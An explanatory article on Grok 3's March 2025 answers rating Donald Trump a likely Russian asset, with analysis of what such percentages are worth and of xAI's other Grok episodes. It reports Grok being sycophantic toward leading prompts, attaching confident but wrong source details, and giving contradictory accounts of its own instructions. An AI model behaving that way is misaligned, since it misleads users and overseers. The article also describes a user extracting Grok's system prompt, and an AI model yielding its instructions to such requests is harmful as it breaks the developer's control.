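# Grok 3's answers rating Donald Trump a likely Russian asset (2025)

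## What did Grok 3 say about Trump and Russia, and how did the answer spread?

In early March 2025 several people asked Grok 3, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, how likely it was that US President Donald Trump was a "Putin-compromised asset", and shared the replies. Most gave a likelihood of about 75–85%. A chatbot's estimate is not evidence about Trump, and nobody has proved that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, has such a hold over him. The replies attracted attention mainly because Musk was then working for Trump and had advertised Grok as exceptionally truthful.

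Grok is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Elon Musk presented its third version in a livestream on Monday 17 February 2025 and warned users to "expect some imperfections at first", as Axios reported in *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025). Paying subscribers to X, Musk's social network, could use it there and on Grok's own website. In *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), an announcement dated 19 February, xAI promised everyone else access with usage limits. According to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, Musk told the launch audience that curiosity about the universe made for "a maximally truth-seeking AI", even where the truth was at odds with political correctness. On the day of the launch, the White House described Musk in a court filing as a "senior adviser to the president", according to CBS News' *Musk is not an employee of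 DOGE*. DOGE was the federal cost-cutting drive that most people thought he ran.

Grok's answers depend first on training, in which developers set the model's internal weights using large amounts of text and then examples or ratings of good answers. The answers also depend on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and can change in minutes without retraining the model. In February 2025, an xAI employee's change to the prompt briefly blocked answers that named Musk and Trump as spreaders of misinformation, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). Grok 3 could also look things up on the internet, and the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) pointed out in the week of the launch that the model drew on X users' posts when composing replies.

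### The question and the answer

In the prompt that news sites reprinted, a user asked Grok for the likelihood, from 1 to 100, that Trump is a Putin-compromised asset. The user told Grok to consider all publicly available information from 1980 on, and Trump's "failure to ever say anything negative about Putin" although he "has no issue attacking allies". Crooks and Liars' *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot* (2025) and Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot estimates '75-85% likelihood Trump is a Putin-compromised asset'* (2025), both on left-leaning American sites, print the same wording. The prompt presents its description of Trump's conduct as an established fact, and Grok's answer repeats that description as a reason for the high figure.

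The phrase "Putin-compromised asset" is also ambiguous, and the question doesn't define it. Intelligence services usually use "asset" to mean a source or agent whom an officer handles, but people also use the word for someone who is useful to a foreign power without knowing it.

Grok 3's reply was a short essay that ended with a probability. In *Elon's Grok Chatbot Calculates Probability That Trump Is a Russian Asset*, Al-Sibai (2025) quoted its description of a "complex web of financial ties, personal interactions, political behavior, and circumstantial evidence". She reported that it covered Trump's dealings with Soviet and later Russian officials, the KGB (the Soviet security service) and Russian organised crime.

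Much of the argument was about Trump's finances. According to the answer, Trump went through bankruptcies in the 1990s and 2000s and came to rely increasingly on funding from sources tied to Russia and other former Soviet states. As evidence, it stated that Donald Trump Jr. had described Russians in 2008 as a "pretty disproportionate cross-section" of many of the family's assets, and that Eric Trump had claimed in 2014 that the family had all the funding it needed out of Russia. Near the end, the answer described these financial ties as "decades-long, opaque, and substantial".

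After discussing money, the answer turned to Russian intentions, relying on leaked Kremlin documents that The Guardian had reported on in 2021. According to Grok, the documents suggested that Putin had personally approved an operation to back Trump in 2016, that he regarded Trump as mentally unstable and open to exploitation, and that compromising material from Trump's visits to Moscow might exist.

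The names and years in this answer should not add too much to its authority, because Grok 3 had just done badly when CJR tested how well it could identify news sources. CJR gave it quotations from 200 news articles and asked for the publisher, date and web address of each. Grok 3 identified the right article 21% of the time, answered completely correctly in five cases out of 200, and never declined to answer. Many of its links did not work. Tracing a quotation is a different task from assembling a case about a politician, so the test does not show that any particular reference in the Trump answer was wrong, but it does mean that Grok 3's references needed checking before anyone repeated them, even when they looked specific.

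Grok 3's last argument was based on Trump's behaviour, above all his "unwavering refusal to criticize Putin despite attacking allies", which repeats the questioner's own premise almost word for word. According to The SamurAI's *Trump 'Compromised' Says Musk's Own AI* (2025), an issue of an AI newsletter, at least one version of the answer gave the example of the 2018 Helsinki meeting, where Trump took Putin's side against the US intelligence agencies.

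The answer also contained qualifications, which the headlines mostly left out. Grok 3 wrote that no "smoking gun" proves direct control. It suggested that Trump could be a "useful idiot", someone who serves another's cause without understanding it, because "Trump's ego and debts make him unwittingly pliable". It also listed ideological alignment and naivety as possible explanations of the same facts. It put the likelihood that Trump was a Russian asset at 75–85%, "leaning toward the higher end" because his behaviour had been consistent and his ties to Russia went back a long way.

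The passages that the press printed show no calculation linking the evidence to Grok's percentage range. Grok gave no starting probability and no weight for any item. It said the points "tilt the scale", said it was adjusting for uncertainty, and then gave the percentage.

### From a shared chat to the newspapers

The earliest dated copy in the coverage is an X post by Jeffrey Levy, which The SamurAI reproduced. It is timestamped 7:57 PM on 4 March 2025, with no time zone. Levy reported the 75–85% estimate, tagged Musk, both major parties' accounts, two news agencies and several well-known Democrats, and asked whether anyone wanted to address it publicly. He also linked to the conversation, using a Grok feature that lets users publish their chats. Such a link is better evidence than a screenshot, which anyone can crop or fake.

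Trump addressed a joint session of Congress that same evening. EJ Montini, an opinion columnist at the Arizona Republic, then wrote a column about the answer and the speech, which most later coverage picked up. Raw Story says Montini wrote it on Tuesday 4 March, while Newsweek says it was published on Wednesday 5 March. Montini ends by wondering whether Putin enjoyed the speech, so he must have finished the column after Trump spoke, or at least written it for readers who would see it afterwards. Trump stopped at about 11 p.m. in Washington, which was 9 p.m. in Phoenix. A column that went online late on Tuesday evening in Arizona would carry Wednesday's date on the East Coast, so both outlets may be right, and the safest dating is the night of 4 to 5 March.

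The origin of the question's wording is uncertain. Al-Sibai credits Montini with the prompt, while Crooks and Liars, Raw Story and Newsweek give its wording without identifying who typed it. Montini probably took up a question that was already going round X, though he may still have run it himself. Levy's post has the same unusual phrase and the same range, and it very probably predates Montini's column. The newsletter's summary of the chat that Levy linked also matches what Montini quoted about the Russian money, the sons' comments, and the silence about Putin in contrast to the attacks on allies.

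Newsweek staff put the same question to Grok several times on the Wednesday and got similar replies each time, although the upper end of the range rose to 90% once. Repeating the question was useful because a language model normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies, and a single screenshot may show an unusual one. CJR had described a less stable answer two weeks earlier. Musk had posted a reply in which Grok 3 dismissed the technology news site The Information as "garbage", but when NBC News ran follow-up tests, Grok repeatedly called the site well regarded.

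Reluctant Rebel's *There's a Strong Chance Trump Is 'Russian Asset'* (2025), a blog post that reprints much of the Newsweek article, includes more of Grok's replies to the magazine's staff. In one reply, Grok organised the case into "three pillars": financial ties, intelligence about Russian intent, and Trump's consistent behaviour. It also wrote that the useful-idiot scenario fitted the pattern as well as deliberate collusion might. Newsweek then asked only whether Trump was "a Russian asset", without the instruction about Putin and the allies. Grok answered 85 out of 100 and added that this was not proof beyond reasonable doubt but was "way past coincidence".

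The high number therefore did not depend entirely on the loaded second sentence. The runs are still not fully independent, because by Wednesday the 75–85% figure was circulating on X, which Grok 3 could search, and some later replies may have drawn on it.

Ed Krassenstein, a prominent critic of Trump on X, posted his own version. The only detailed account of it comes from Sea and Job, a weak source that calls Trump a former president even though he was in the second month of his second term. It quotes Krassenstein's question in slightly different words, but with the same scale, starting year and contrast between Putin and the allies. Grok replied with a range of 75–90%, leaning towards 85–90%, and called this "a probabilistic judgment, not a verdict". Sea and Job's opening paragraphs gave only the 85–90% figure.

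The wording became stronger in much the same way. Grok's answer leaned towards describing Trump as someone whose vanity and debt made him pliable without his knowing it. Newsweek reported that Grok had found a 75 to 85 percent chance that Trump was "a Russian spy", and Raw Story paraphrased the answer as meaning that he "more or less works for Putin". Reluctant Rebel then asked what should happen to traitors. The same percentage was attached to both descriptions, although a spy, unlike a useful idiot, knows what he is doing.

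Many of the writers who covered the answer treated it as a joke on Musk. Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, called it "hilariously ironic" that a chatbot Musk paid for would produce such an answer about his ally. Crooks and Liars used Musk's truth-seeking slogan against him, arguing that Trump's supporters could hardly reject a machine he had vouched for. X users' habit of asking Grok to settle their arguments, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* later described, also helped the answer spread. So did Musk's promotion of Grok as the most "based" chatbot, meaning the one least bound by liberal orthodoxy. That promotion made an accusation against Trump look like an admission against interest, although a language model, unlike a witness who speaks against his own side, has nothing to lose.

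It is hard to establish how many people saw the answer. AI Newspaper Today's *When AI Makes Political Judgments* counts 5,369 upvotes and 127 comments on one Reddit post about it, and reports that commenters split almost evenly between treating the answer as validation and blaming the prompt. The article names no individual author and does not explain how it sorted the comments, so the upvote count is more usable than the reported split. TechIssuesToday, which described Montini's piece as a USA Today column (the two papers then had the same owner), put his question to five rival chatbots and received responses ranging from refusals to an estimate of 80–85%.

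## What is a figure of 75–85% worth?

No one can judge whether 75–85% is too high or too low without knowing what would make the claim true. "Putin-compromised asset" can describe several relationships that differ greatly in how likely and how serious they are.

### What "asset" can mean

John Sipher, a former CIA officer, explained intelligence terms in *Is Trump a Russian Agent?*, a Just Security article written while a special counsel was investigating the Trump campaign's contacts with Russia. He writes that the CIA uses "agent", "asset" and "source" for people who have agreed to help it, usually by breaking their own country's laws. A controlled agent knows what he is doing, meets his handler in secret and follows directions. The CIA also has looser contacts, called witting collaborators, but prefers not to depend on them.

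Russian services work with many people besides recruited spies, including oligarchs, hackers, sympathisers and "useful idiots", according to Sipher. Leverage is different, because a person who fears that someone in Moscow holds *kompromat* (compromising material) on him may try to stay on good terms with the Kremlin even if nobody has recruited him or given him an order.

Sipher, a harsh critic of Trump, gave different answers to three versions of the question, based on the same facts. He thought it unlikely that Trump was a controlled agent, because he believed Trump could neither follow directions nor keep a secret, and a president can hardly slip away from his bodyguards to meet a handler. He found it "entirely plausible" that Trump's dealings with Russians had compromised him somehow. He also said Trump was clearly a useful tool for Russian interests, even if the help was unintentional.

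The journalist Craig Unger, whose 2021 book *American Kompromat* claims that Moscow recruited Trump, defines "asset" differently from the CIA. He told Euronews that an agent is on an intelligence agency's payroll, while an asset is "a reliable friend who will do favours" (Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). Calling a president a foreign asset in the CIA's sense accuses him of something close to treason, whereas Unger's sense need not mean that he ever took an order.

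Grok 3 moved between these meanings. In the answer that the press reprinted, it conceded that nothing proved direct control and suggested that Trump might be unwittingly pliable, but it applied its percentage to the user's undefined phrase. In another answer, which a forum user posted, Grok defined an asset as anyone whom Putin or Russian interests influence or control, wittingly or not, whether through money, blackmail or ideological alignment. Later in the same answer, it listed ideological alignment as an alternative to compromise. A politician who simply agrees with Putin would therefore be an asset under Grok's definition but not under its later distinction.

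A broad claim is always at least as probable as a narrower one that it contains. Someone could consistently give 80% to "Trump is useful to Russia, knowingly or not" and 2% to "Trump takes orders from Russian intelligence". Headlines that presented Grok's figure as the probability that Trump was a spy applied the broad claim's number to the narrow one.

### What investigators found

Official investigators had access to witnesses, legal powers and classified material that no chatbot had. The report by Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, came out in April 2019. According to a summary for the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Kruzel 2019, *The Mueller report*), Mueller found numerous contacts between the Trump campaign and Russia. He also found that the Russian government expected to benefit from a Trump presidency and worked to bring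 one about, and that the campaign expected to gain from material Russia had stolen. But the investigation "did not establish" that members of the campaign had conspired or coordinated with the Russian government in its interference. That conclusion concerns criminal conduct around one election and leaves open whether Russia had some other hold on Trump.

The Senate Intelligence Committee came closer to that question in August 2020, in the fifth volume of its report. *A Collusion Reading Diary* (Carney, Fry and colleagues, 2020) notes that the committee did not have to limit itself to what it could prove beyond reasonable doubt. It also examined counterintelligence risks, meaning ways a foreign service might gain access or influence, whereas Mueller kept to crimes. The committee stated outright that Konstantin Kilimnik was a Russian intelligence officer. Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign chairman,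 had passed internal polling data to him. Neither Mueller nor the senators could work out why, or what Kilimnik did with it.

The chapter most relevant to the word "compromised" covers alleged *kompromat* from Trump's visits to Moscow. Carney and colleagues report that the Senate committee looked into three sets of allegations and did not specifically corroborate any of them. The committee also knew of a realistic fake video of someone who looked like Trump. Much of the chapter is redacted, so the published text cannot rule out compromising material. Grok suggested that such material might exist, a possibility the committee had examined but not confirmed.

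Senators drew opposite conclusions from the same volume. Jim Risch, a Republican, voted against it and held that the committee had found no evidence of collusion by Trump and should have said so in the text, according to his office's *Risch on Final Volume of Senate Intelligence Committee's Russia Investigation* (2020). Additional views that Senator Heinrich's office published state that members of Trump's campaign "cooperated" with Russian efforts to get him elected. The disagreement is partly about different people, since Risch was describing Trump and the additional views describe members of his campaign. Neither statement establishes that Trump was an asset.

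In August 2026, the White House declassified records of an FBI investigation code-named "Oxferd Comma". The FBI had opened it in May 2017 to find out whether Trump was acting for Russia, soon after he fired the bureau's director, James Comey. Jacobs and Brown reported in *White House declassifies info on secret FBI probe* (2026), a CBS News article, that an administration official said the case became part of Mueller's inquiry and turned out to have no merit.

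A New York Times analysis disputes that account. Raw Story's *Trove of documents fuels new questions on why Trump-election probe collapsed* (2026) summarises the analysis as saying that Mueller's mandate covered only criminal conduct and that the national security question faded without a full investigation. Michael Sellers, a former CIA Russia specialist, reached a similar view after reading the files. In *The FBI Opened a Secret Investigation Into Whether President Trump Was Working* (2026), he quotes the opening memo, in which the question is whether Trump had acted for Russia "wittingly or unwittingly". That wording is almost as broad as Grok's definition. A broad question does no harm at the start of an investigation, because investigators can separate the possibilities later.

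The view that the inquiry was unfinished is better supported. The official spoke for an administration with an obvious interest in the answer, and Carney and colleagues described Mueller's limits in 2020, long before the files came out. An unfinished inquiry is a reason to be uncertain about Trump, but it doesn't support a figure as high as 80%.

A far more specific accusation was spreading just before people questioned Grok. On 20 February 2025, Alnur Mussayev, a former Soviet and Kazakh security official, wrote on Facebook that the KGB had recruited Trump in Moscow in 1987 and given him the code name "Krasnov". Nilsson-Julien found that Mussayev offered no proof and that the KGB directorate he claimed to have served in guarded against economic espionage. The fact-checking site Snopes (2025) searched Russian-language sources and also found that the directorate was not responsible for recruiting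 foreign agents. Snopes added that such claims are almost impossible to check because no spy agency would publish the records.

Even so, one thread on X that called Trump "Krasnov" got more than a million views. Grok 3 drew on such posts, and less than two weeks before its answers appeared, the amount of text linking Trump to Russian intelligence had grown considerably without a similar increase in evidence.

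### Other wordings and other chatbots

The question included instructions on what to take into account, so it was a leading question, one whose wording presupposes or favours an answer. Language models are vulnerable to such wording because of sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. Training can encourage sycophancy if the people who rate a model's answers prefer those that agree with them.

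On the forum, one commenter objected that the prompt was steering Grok towards the desired result. A second replied that he had removed the offending part and the rating had gone up. He did not post his edited prompt, but Grok's reply still starts from public information since 1980, so he almost certainly cut the clause about Trump's silence on Putin and attacks on allies. A third commenter asked Perplexity, an AI search service, and told it to leave out Grok's analysis.

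TechIssuesToday kept the original wording and changed the chatbot. The table sets these results beside the first published answer.

| Chatbot | Question | Likelihood given |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Original wording | 75–85% |
| Grok 3 | Without the clause on Putin and allies (forum user) | 75–90%, best estimate 85% |
| ChatGPT | Original wording | 60–85% |
| Meta AI | Original wording, then a request for independent analysis | 80–85% |
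| DeepSeek | Original wording | 40% |
| Claude | Original wording | No number |
| Gemini | Original wording | Declined to answer |
| Perplexity | Own wording, excluding Grok's analysis (forum user) | 60–70% |

The forum user's result, like the one Newsweek got with a shorter question, shows that Grok could produce a high figure without the loaded clause, but not that the clause had no effect. Each figure comes from a single run, and another might have given 70% or 90%. Measuring the effect would require asking each version of the question in many fresh conversations and comparing the averages.

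The shortened prompt was also far from neutral. It apparently still named one suspicion and asked for a number between 1 and 100, a scale with no zero. The contrast between Putin and the allies reappeared in Grok's reply, perhaps from general reporting on Trump or copies of the original answer online.

One easy check for sycophancy is to ask a model, in separate conversations, how likely a claim is and how likely its opposite is. The two answers should add up to about 100%. A model that tends to agree with whatever the user proposes will give both a high figure, and the sum will be well above 100%.

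The question's wording may not fully explain Grok's figure, because other chatbots responded differently. DeepSeek received the same leading question and answered 40, citing the lack of a "smoking gun". Claude answered that the matter was too speculative without classified data, and Gemini declined to discuss it. Developers' choices about how to handle political questions evidently affected the responses too.

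The agreement between Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI may not be independent confirmation. The chatbots kept returning to the same material, such as Trump's business ties and Russia's election interference, probably because their developers had trained them on much of the same journalism and many of the same official reports. TechIssuesToday found the agreement partly reassuring but also raised the possibility of an echo chamber. Meta AI's first reply repeated the news about Grok, and it gave a separate estimate only when asked again. TechIssuesToday then settled on its own estimate of 60–65%, roughly the middle of the chatbots' range, which suggests that such numbers easily become a starting point for human judgement.

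Grok and ChatGPT may be more closely connected, because Musk admitted in 2026 that xAI had partly distilled Grok from OpenAI's models. This means xAI trained Grok partly on those models' outputs, which passes on some of their knowledge and habits. If xAI did this with Grok 3, a similar answer from ChatGPT adds little evidence, because part of Grok's judgement may have come from OpenAI's models.

### From a list of clues to a percentage

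Overlap between sources can greatly change a probability, as a small calculation shows. Its numbers are invented, and none is an estimate about Trump.

Suppose that a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone looks at the evidence. In odds, that is 1 to 9. Now suppose that five clues turn up, each three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on evidence, says to multiply the odds by three for each independent clue:

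1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243/9 = 27

Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of 27/28, or about 96%. But if all five clues repeat a single fact, the factor of three applies only once, so the odds are 3 to 9 and the probability is 25%. A reader would see the same five clues in both cases.

With these invented values, three independent clues give 75% and four give 90%, so a figure of 75–85% depends on how many of the clues are independent. It also depends on the starting probability. If the claim starts at 1% instead of 10%, five independent clues raise it to about 71%, while one clue repeated five times raises it to only 3%.

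Many of the items on Grok's list overlap. The account of Trump's funding after his bankruptcies, the remark by Donald Trump Jr. and the one attributed to Eric Trump all concern Russian money in the family business. They may corroborate one another about that money, but they are not three separate signs that Putin controls Trump. Trump's conduct at the Helsinki meeting is likewise an example of the deference to Putin that Grok had already counted.

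The answer on the forum contains an even clearer example of overlapping sources. It cited a claim by Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer, that the agency had targeted Trump in 1987, and added that Unger's books echoed this view. Nilsson-Julien reports that Shvets was one of Unger's key sources for *American Kompromat*, so the book is largely not independent support for his claim.

Each clue also needs the right weight. Trump's reluctance to criticise Putin would be expected if he were under Russian leverage, but also if he admired strong rulers or hoped to make a deal. If the behaviour is nearly as likely under those other explanations, its factor is close to one and it hardly changes the odds. The same applies to Russia's wish to see him elected, since a government can prefer a candidate for his policies without having leverage over him.

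Some evidence against the suspicion should lower the odds. The forum answer mentioned sanctions on Russia and military aid to Ukraine during Trump's presidency, but discounted them, saying that Congress or his aides had often pushed these measures through over his objections. That may be fair, but an analyst who explains away contrary evidence and takes supporting evidence at face value will reach a high figure for almost any suspicion.

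### Could Grok's percentages be calibrated?

People can make good probability judgements without writing out a calculation. Experienced weather forecasters do it, and the test of their skill is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many claims an 80% probability, about 80% of them should prove true. Researchers can measure a chatbot's calibration by comparing its stated probabilities with the known answers to a large set of questions.

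Nobody can score Grok's answer because it is not known whether Trump is a Russian asset. Even a definitive disclosure would provide little evidence about Grok's calibration. If the claim turned out to be true, forecasters who had said 55% and 85% would both have been on the right side, and one case is not enough to determine which of them judges better.

Grok also seems to have used its percentage loosely. The answer on the forum attributes the remaining 10–25% to the lack of conclusive proof, but if 75–90% is a probability, the remainder is the chance that the claim is false. Missing proof is a reason to change the estimate or widen the range. The answer uses the percentage to grade the strength of the case, as people often do in conversation, rather than to give a probability.

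The closest evidence on Grok 3's confidence is the CJR test, in which it usually failed to identify the source of a quotation. A calibrated system with that record would have expressed doubt about most of its replies. Grok 3 instead gave more answers than its predecessor, Grok 2, and presented them with what the testers called "impressive-sounding details and certainty". Its confident tone was therefore a poor guide to whether it was right. The testers did not ask for percentages, so the result does not show how far off the Trump figure might be.

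References to respected newspapers can make that tone more persuasive. CJR also described tests in which BBC News asked popular chatbots about current affairs, and the chatbots altered or invented more than a tenth of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. Earlier BBC research found that audiences are more likely to trust an AI answer that cites a brand such as the BBC, even if the answer is wrong.

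## How did Musk and xAI respond?

Musk, xAI and the White House do not seem to have commented publicly on the Russian-asset answers. Al-Sibai reported no statement from any of them, and none appears in later coverage, though Musk posts on X so often that journalists could have missed a passing reply.

xAI's silence is weak evidence of what it thought, because the company often didn't answer journalists. Nolan got no immediate reply when she asked about the February change to Grok's prompt, though she had written outside office hours. In May xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer, and in July it did not respond to PolitiFact. The company's actions after other embarrassing answers are better evidence.

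### The answers that came before

Musk had few good ways to respond. He had promoted Grok as truthful, so rejecting the estimate would have meant admitting that it could be badly wrong on a serious matter. He could hardly defend the estimate while advising Trump, and blocking it would have looked like censorship.

Grok had also given unflattering answers about Musk before. In late 2024 it named him as one of the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that when users asked Grok that question in January 2025 and required a yes or no, it chose no. When Fortune asked for its reasons, Grok cited several, including working conditions at Tesla, Musk's settlement of securities fraud charges and his posts about COVID-19 vaccines, but it also credited him with contributions to innovation. A yes-or-no answer cannot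 express that mixed assessment, much as a number from 1 to 100 hides the uncertainty behind it.

These answers predate Grok 3, but the new model gave similar ones. In its first week it called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation and named Trump and Putin as the greatest threats to American democracy, according to *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), an article from the technology news site The Decoder. With internet search switched on, Grok also criticised Trump for falling for Russian propaganda against Ukraine. The estimate that users shared in March was consistent with these earlier answers.

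However, The Decoder noted that Grok's answers varied with the wording of the prompt and by chance, and that it sometimes defended Musk and Trump. Users had more reason to share replies in which Musk's own product criticized him, so the viral answers probably make Grok look more critical than it was.

### The death-penalty patch

xAI acted quickly in one case that February. Users asked Grok 3 who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and it named Trump. The Verge, a technology news site, asked a similar question about influence over public discourse and technology, and Grok named Musk. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure".

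xAI first added an instruction to the system prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on who should die. The company promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause. Deccan Herald (2025) reported that Grok afterwards answered such questions with "As an AI, I am not allowed to make that choice."

The patch did not change the model's weights, so whatever made Grok 3 produce those names was still there but no longer showed in answers to that type of question. The refusal also applied to everyone, so xAI could protect Trump and Musk without naming them.

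### The misinformation instruction

Within days, users found a change to Grok's prompt that mentioned Musk and Trump. Jackson (2025), in *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk “Spread Misinformation”*, described a user who had asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed when working out who spread the most disinformation. The instructions included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Chatbots can invent instructions when asked to show them, so the printout alone would have been weak evidence, but Babuschkin confirmed that this instruction was real.

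Babuschkin said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He said that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He thought the episode showed the value of letting users read the prompts.

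Parts of this account are open to doubt. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it, which fits poorly with a policy of openness. Babuschkin replied that the rule was meant to keep the prompt's text out of ordinary answers. The Decoder also reported that the change had got past a review before a larger update went live. If so, xAI's procedures were partly at fault, along with the new employee. Nobody outside the company could check who had ordered the change, and Babuschkin had an interest in clearing his employer.

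Still, the instruction was crude and easy to find, which is more consistent with his account of a hasty employee than with a careful plan. His account also raises a question about the culture he mentioned, since the employee evidently believed that shielding Musk and Trump from criticism would help.

When The Decoder repeated the misinformation question in April, Grok's answer no longer named Musk or Trump and described the largest source as hard to identify. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both kept to this answer when the testers rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that xAI might have further trained the model or adjusted the probabilities of its outputs, either of which would change answers without a change to the prompt. The consistency across rewordings supports that suspicion, but a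 handful of tests cannot show whether xAI intended this answer or changed it as a side effect of a broader update.

### "White genocide" in May

On 14 May 2025 Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that white farmers there are victims of an organised campaign of racial killing. It brought this up in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the name changes of HBO's streaming service. The behaviour lasted several hours, and many of the replies were then deleted.

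xAI explained the next day that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies and values. The company named no culprit, and it did not mention any consequences for whoever was responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Grok itself was no help. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea, but told other users that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real.

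Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output very fast, with no regard for the rest of its behaviour, would edit the system prompt. That explains why the topic turned up in conversations about baseball. A day later Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly called for scepticism towards "mainstream narratives" in general.

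This time xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could see and comment on each change. It also said it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, since someone had got around the existing review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Publishing the prompt was better than relying on users to extract it from the chatbot, but it doesn't reveal training or other adjustments, which The Decoder suspected were behind the April change. When someone asked for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin answered "Good point". Two months later, after Grok had posted several antisemitic messages, members of Congress wrote to xAI asking about the checks it had promised in May and how it tested updates before release (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI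 re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

### Which answers led xAI to act?

The table puts the Russian-asset answers among the other cases from the first half of 2025.

| Month | Grok's output | xAI's reported response |
|---|---|---|
| January | Musk is not a good person | None |
| February | Trump or Musk deserves the death penalty | Prompt patch, promise of a permanent fix |
| February | Answers that left out sources accusing Musk and Trump of misinformation | Removed the instruction and blamed one employee |
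| March | Trump is 75–85% likely to be a "Putin-compromised asset" | None |
| April | No longer names Musk or Trump as top spreaders of misinformation | Said the prompt had not changed |
| May | Unprompted remarks on "white genocide" | Restored the prompt, promised publication, review and monitoring |

The death-penalty case is the only one of these in which xAI openly stopped Grok from giving an answer it had produced without tampering. When xAI removed the misinformation instruction in February and restored the prompt in May, it was reversing changes that it said nobody had approved. It did not visibly intervene when Grok only criticized Trump or Musk, even when the criticism was embarrassing.

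Part of the reason may be practical. A ban on choosing people for execution is easy to write and hard to object to. xAI could have stopped the Russian-asset answers by telling Grok never to estimate how likely accusations against politicians are to be true, but Musk had promised unfiltered answers, and such a rule would have made Grok more like the cautious rivals he criticised. A rule that protected only Trump would have repeated the February mistake while journalists were still writing about it. Euronews published a fact-check of the February episode, *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?* (Jones, 2025), on 3 March, the day before Levy's post. No one at xAI has confirmed that any of this played a role.

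Both unauthorised prompt changes favoured Musk's interests or opinions. The first shielded him from criticism, and the second promoted a claim about South Africa that he often shared. This is grounds for suspicion, but it does not show that he ordered either change, because employees can guess what an owner would like.

A more basic weakness is that the comparison rests on six cases that journalists happened to notice, and a change that xAI never announced would appear in the table as no response. The April answers show how easily that could happen. In August 2025 Grok called Trump "the most notorious criminal" in Washington, citing his felony convictions, in a post that later disappeared, according to Raw Story's *Trump nailed as 'most notorious criminal' by Elon Musk's AI chatbot*. A post on Grok's own account is simple to delete, but the Russian-asset answers had spread as links and copies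 on other people's accounts, so they would have been harder for xAI to withdraw.

Some evidence suggests that xAI did not quietly stop Grok from discussing Trump and Russia, at least at first. In the same April tests, The Decoder asked whether Trump was amplifying Russian propaganda. Grok replied that his rhetoric risked legitimising disinformation "even if he's not intentionally acting as a puppet". This is milder than a likelihood rating near 80%, but the question was also different.

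On 9 July, Musk wrote, "Grok was too compliant to user prompts. Too eager to please and be manipulated." This explanation could also apply to answers prompted by a leading question, but he was talking about the antisemitic posts, and there is no sign that he had the March answers in mind.

### Grok and the US government

The Russian-asset answers did xAI no visible harm in Washington. Musk's public falling-out with Trump in the early summer of 2025 was a greater risk to its business there, because Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Yet on 14 July the Pentagon picked xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Only days earlier, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in the antisemitic posts.

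The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles technology contracts for the civilian government, had been close to a large deal with xAI but backed out because of those posts, according to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract* (2025), which drew on a Wired report. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon and cited reports that xAI had been a late addition to its programme. She asked how xAI's contract differed from the other companies' and who would answer for Grok's failures, according to her office's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025).

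The GSA changed course that month. The New Republic's *Trump Admin Will Use Elon Musk’s Racist Grok AI Chatbot in Government* reported that the agency had made Grok available to every federal agency for 18 months at a price of 42 cents. More than 30 advocacy groups took their objections to the White House budget office, according to Fortune (2025). Ed Forst, a GSA leader, also warned about Grok, and several agencies moved away from it over security concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster*.

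Contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon to "enhance military decision making", among other purposes (Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a platform planned for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that both were cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. A dispute over limits on military use had kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform.

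Trump's relations with Musk had improved by then. On 2 December 2025 he said that he liked "Elon a lot", though he was unsure whether Musk was back in his circle of friends (Colton, *Trump lays out where he stands with Elon Musk*, 2025). Musk visited the Oval Office that month, and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, according to Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (TIME, October 2026).

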